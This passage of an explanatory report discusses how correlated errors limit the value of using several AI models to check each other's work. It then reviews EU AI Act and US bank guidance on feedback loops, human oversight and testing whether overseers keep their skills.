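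Some results are more favourable. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that three leading models' errors overlapped by only 16.1 per cent when they checked research reports and 20.6 per cent when they checked coding agents' work. If overlap means the share of all the models' errors that they have in common, two independent models that each err 8 per cent of the time would overlap by about 4 per cent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would overlap by about 42 per cent. The models were therefore probably far from independent, but better at catching each other's mistakes than the other studies suggest. This may be because there are more ways to go wrong with a long report than with a choice between two answers.

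In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by one AI model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is a single-author preprint, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

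Adding weaker models to a panel can make its errors more independent but its answers less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones. But a mixed panel of 11 models was right in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies.

Since the correlation varies so much, a firm has to measure it on its own cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, because the models' votes alone can mislead. In one of their experiments, the votes looked more independent as the majority's decisions became less reliable. If the first checker misses 10 per cent of cases, a random audit of 500 would contain about 50 of its misses. If the second checker also missed 30 of those, its true miss rate on such cases could be anywhere from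 about 45 to 74 per cent. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the pair misses more than 1 per cent of all cases.

### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses the data loop in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loop. The high-risk category includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants, but not software that detects financial fraud. It probably also excludes the invoice checker and the airline's seat forecasts.

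The wording may leave a gap. Many companies retrain a model every few months and release a new version instead of letting it learn continuously. They might argue that no single version continues to learn, even though each one trains on its predecessor's decisions.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles requires anyone to test whether those people could still do the work without the system.

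The duties also don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice and is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software, so it probably wouldn't cover a program like AccComp's even at a large bank. KPMG notes that the regulators plan to ask for information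 on AI models, including generative ones and agents.

Under the guidance, a bank should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, even if it bought the model from a supplier. For a lending model, that comparison leaves out refused applicants unless the bank approves some people it would normally refuse. A separate US rule on home-valuation models does require random sample testing.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts with enough influence to get changes made examine the model critically. They should have "appropriate expertise", but banks don't have to measure it. When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing its outputs with outcomes also helps to assess that judgement, which is the closest the guidance comes to a skill test. This check does not cover a loan officer who oversees a model and may have stopped judging applications.

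The EU rule for airport screeners is stricter, because screeners who score poorly on planted threats can be taken off the job. A bank regulator could ask for a similar test using old loan applications. Planted threats have a definite right answer, but even a good loan officer will approve some borrowers who later default, so the regulator would have to set the pass mark carefully.
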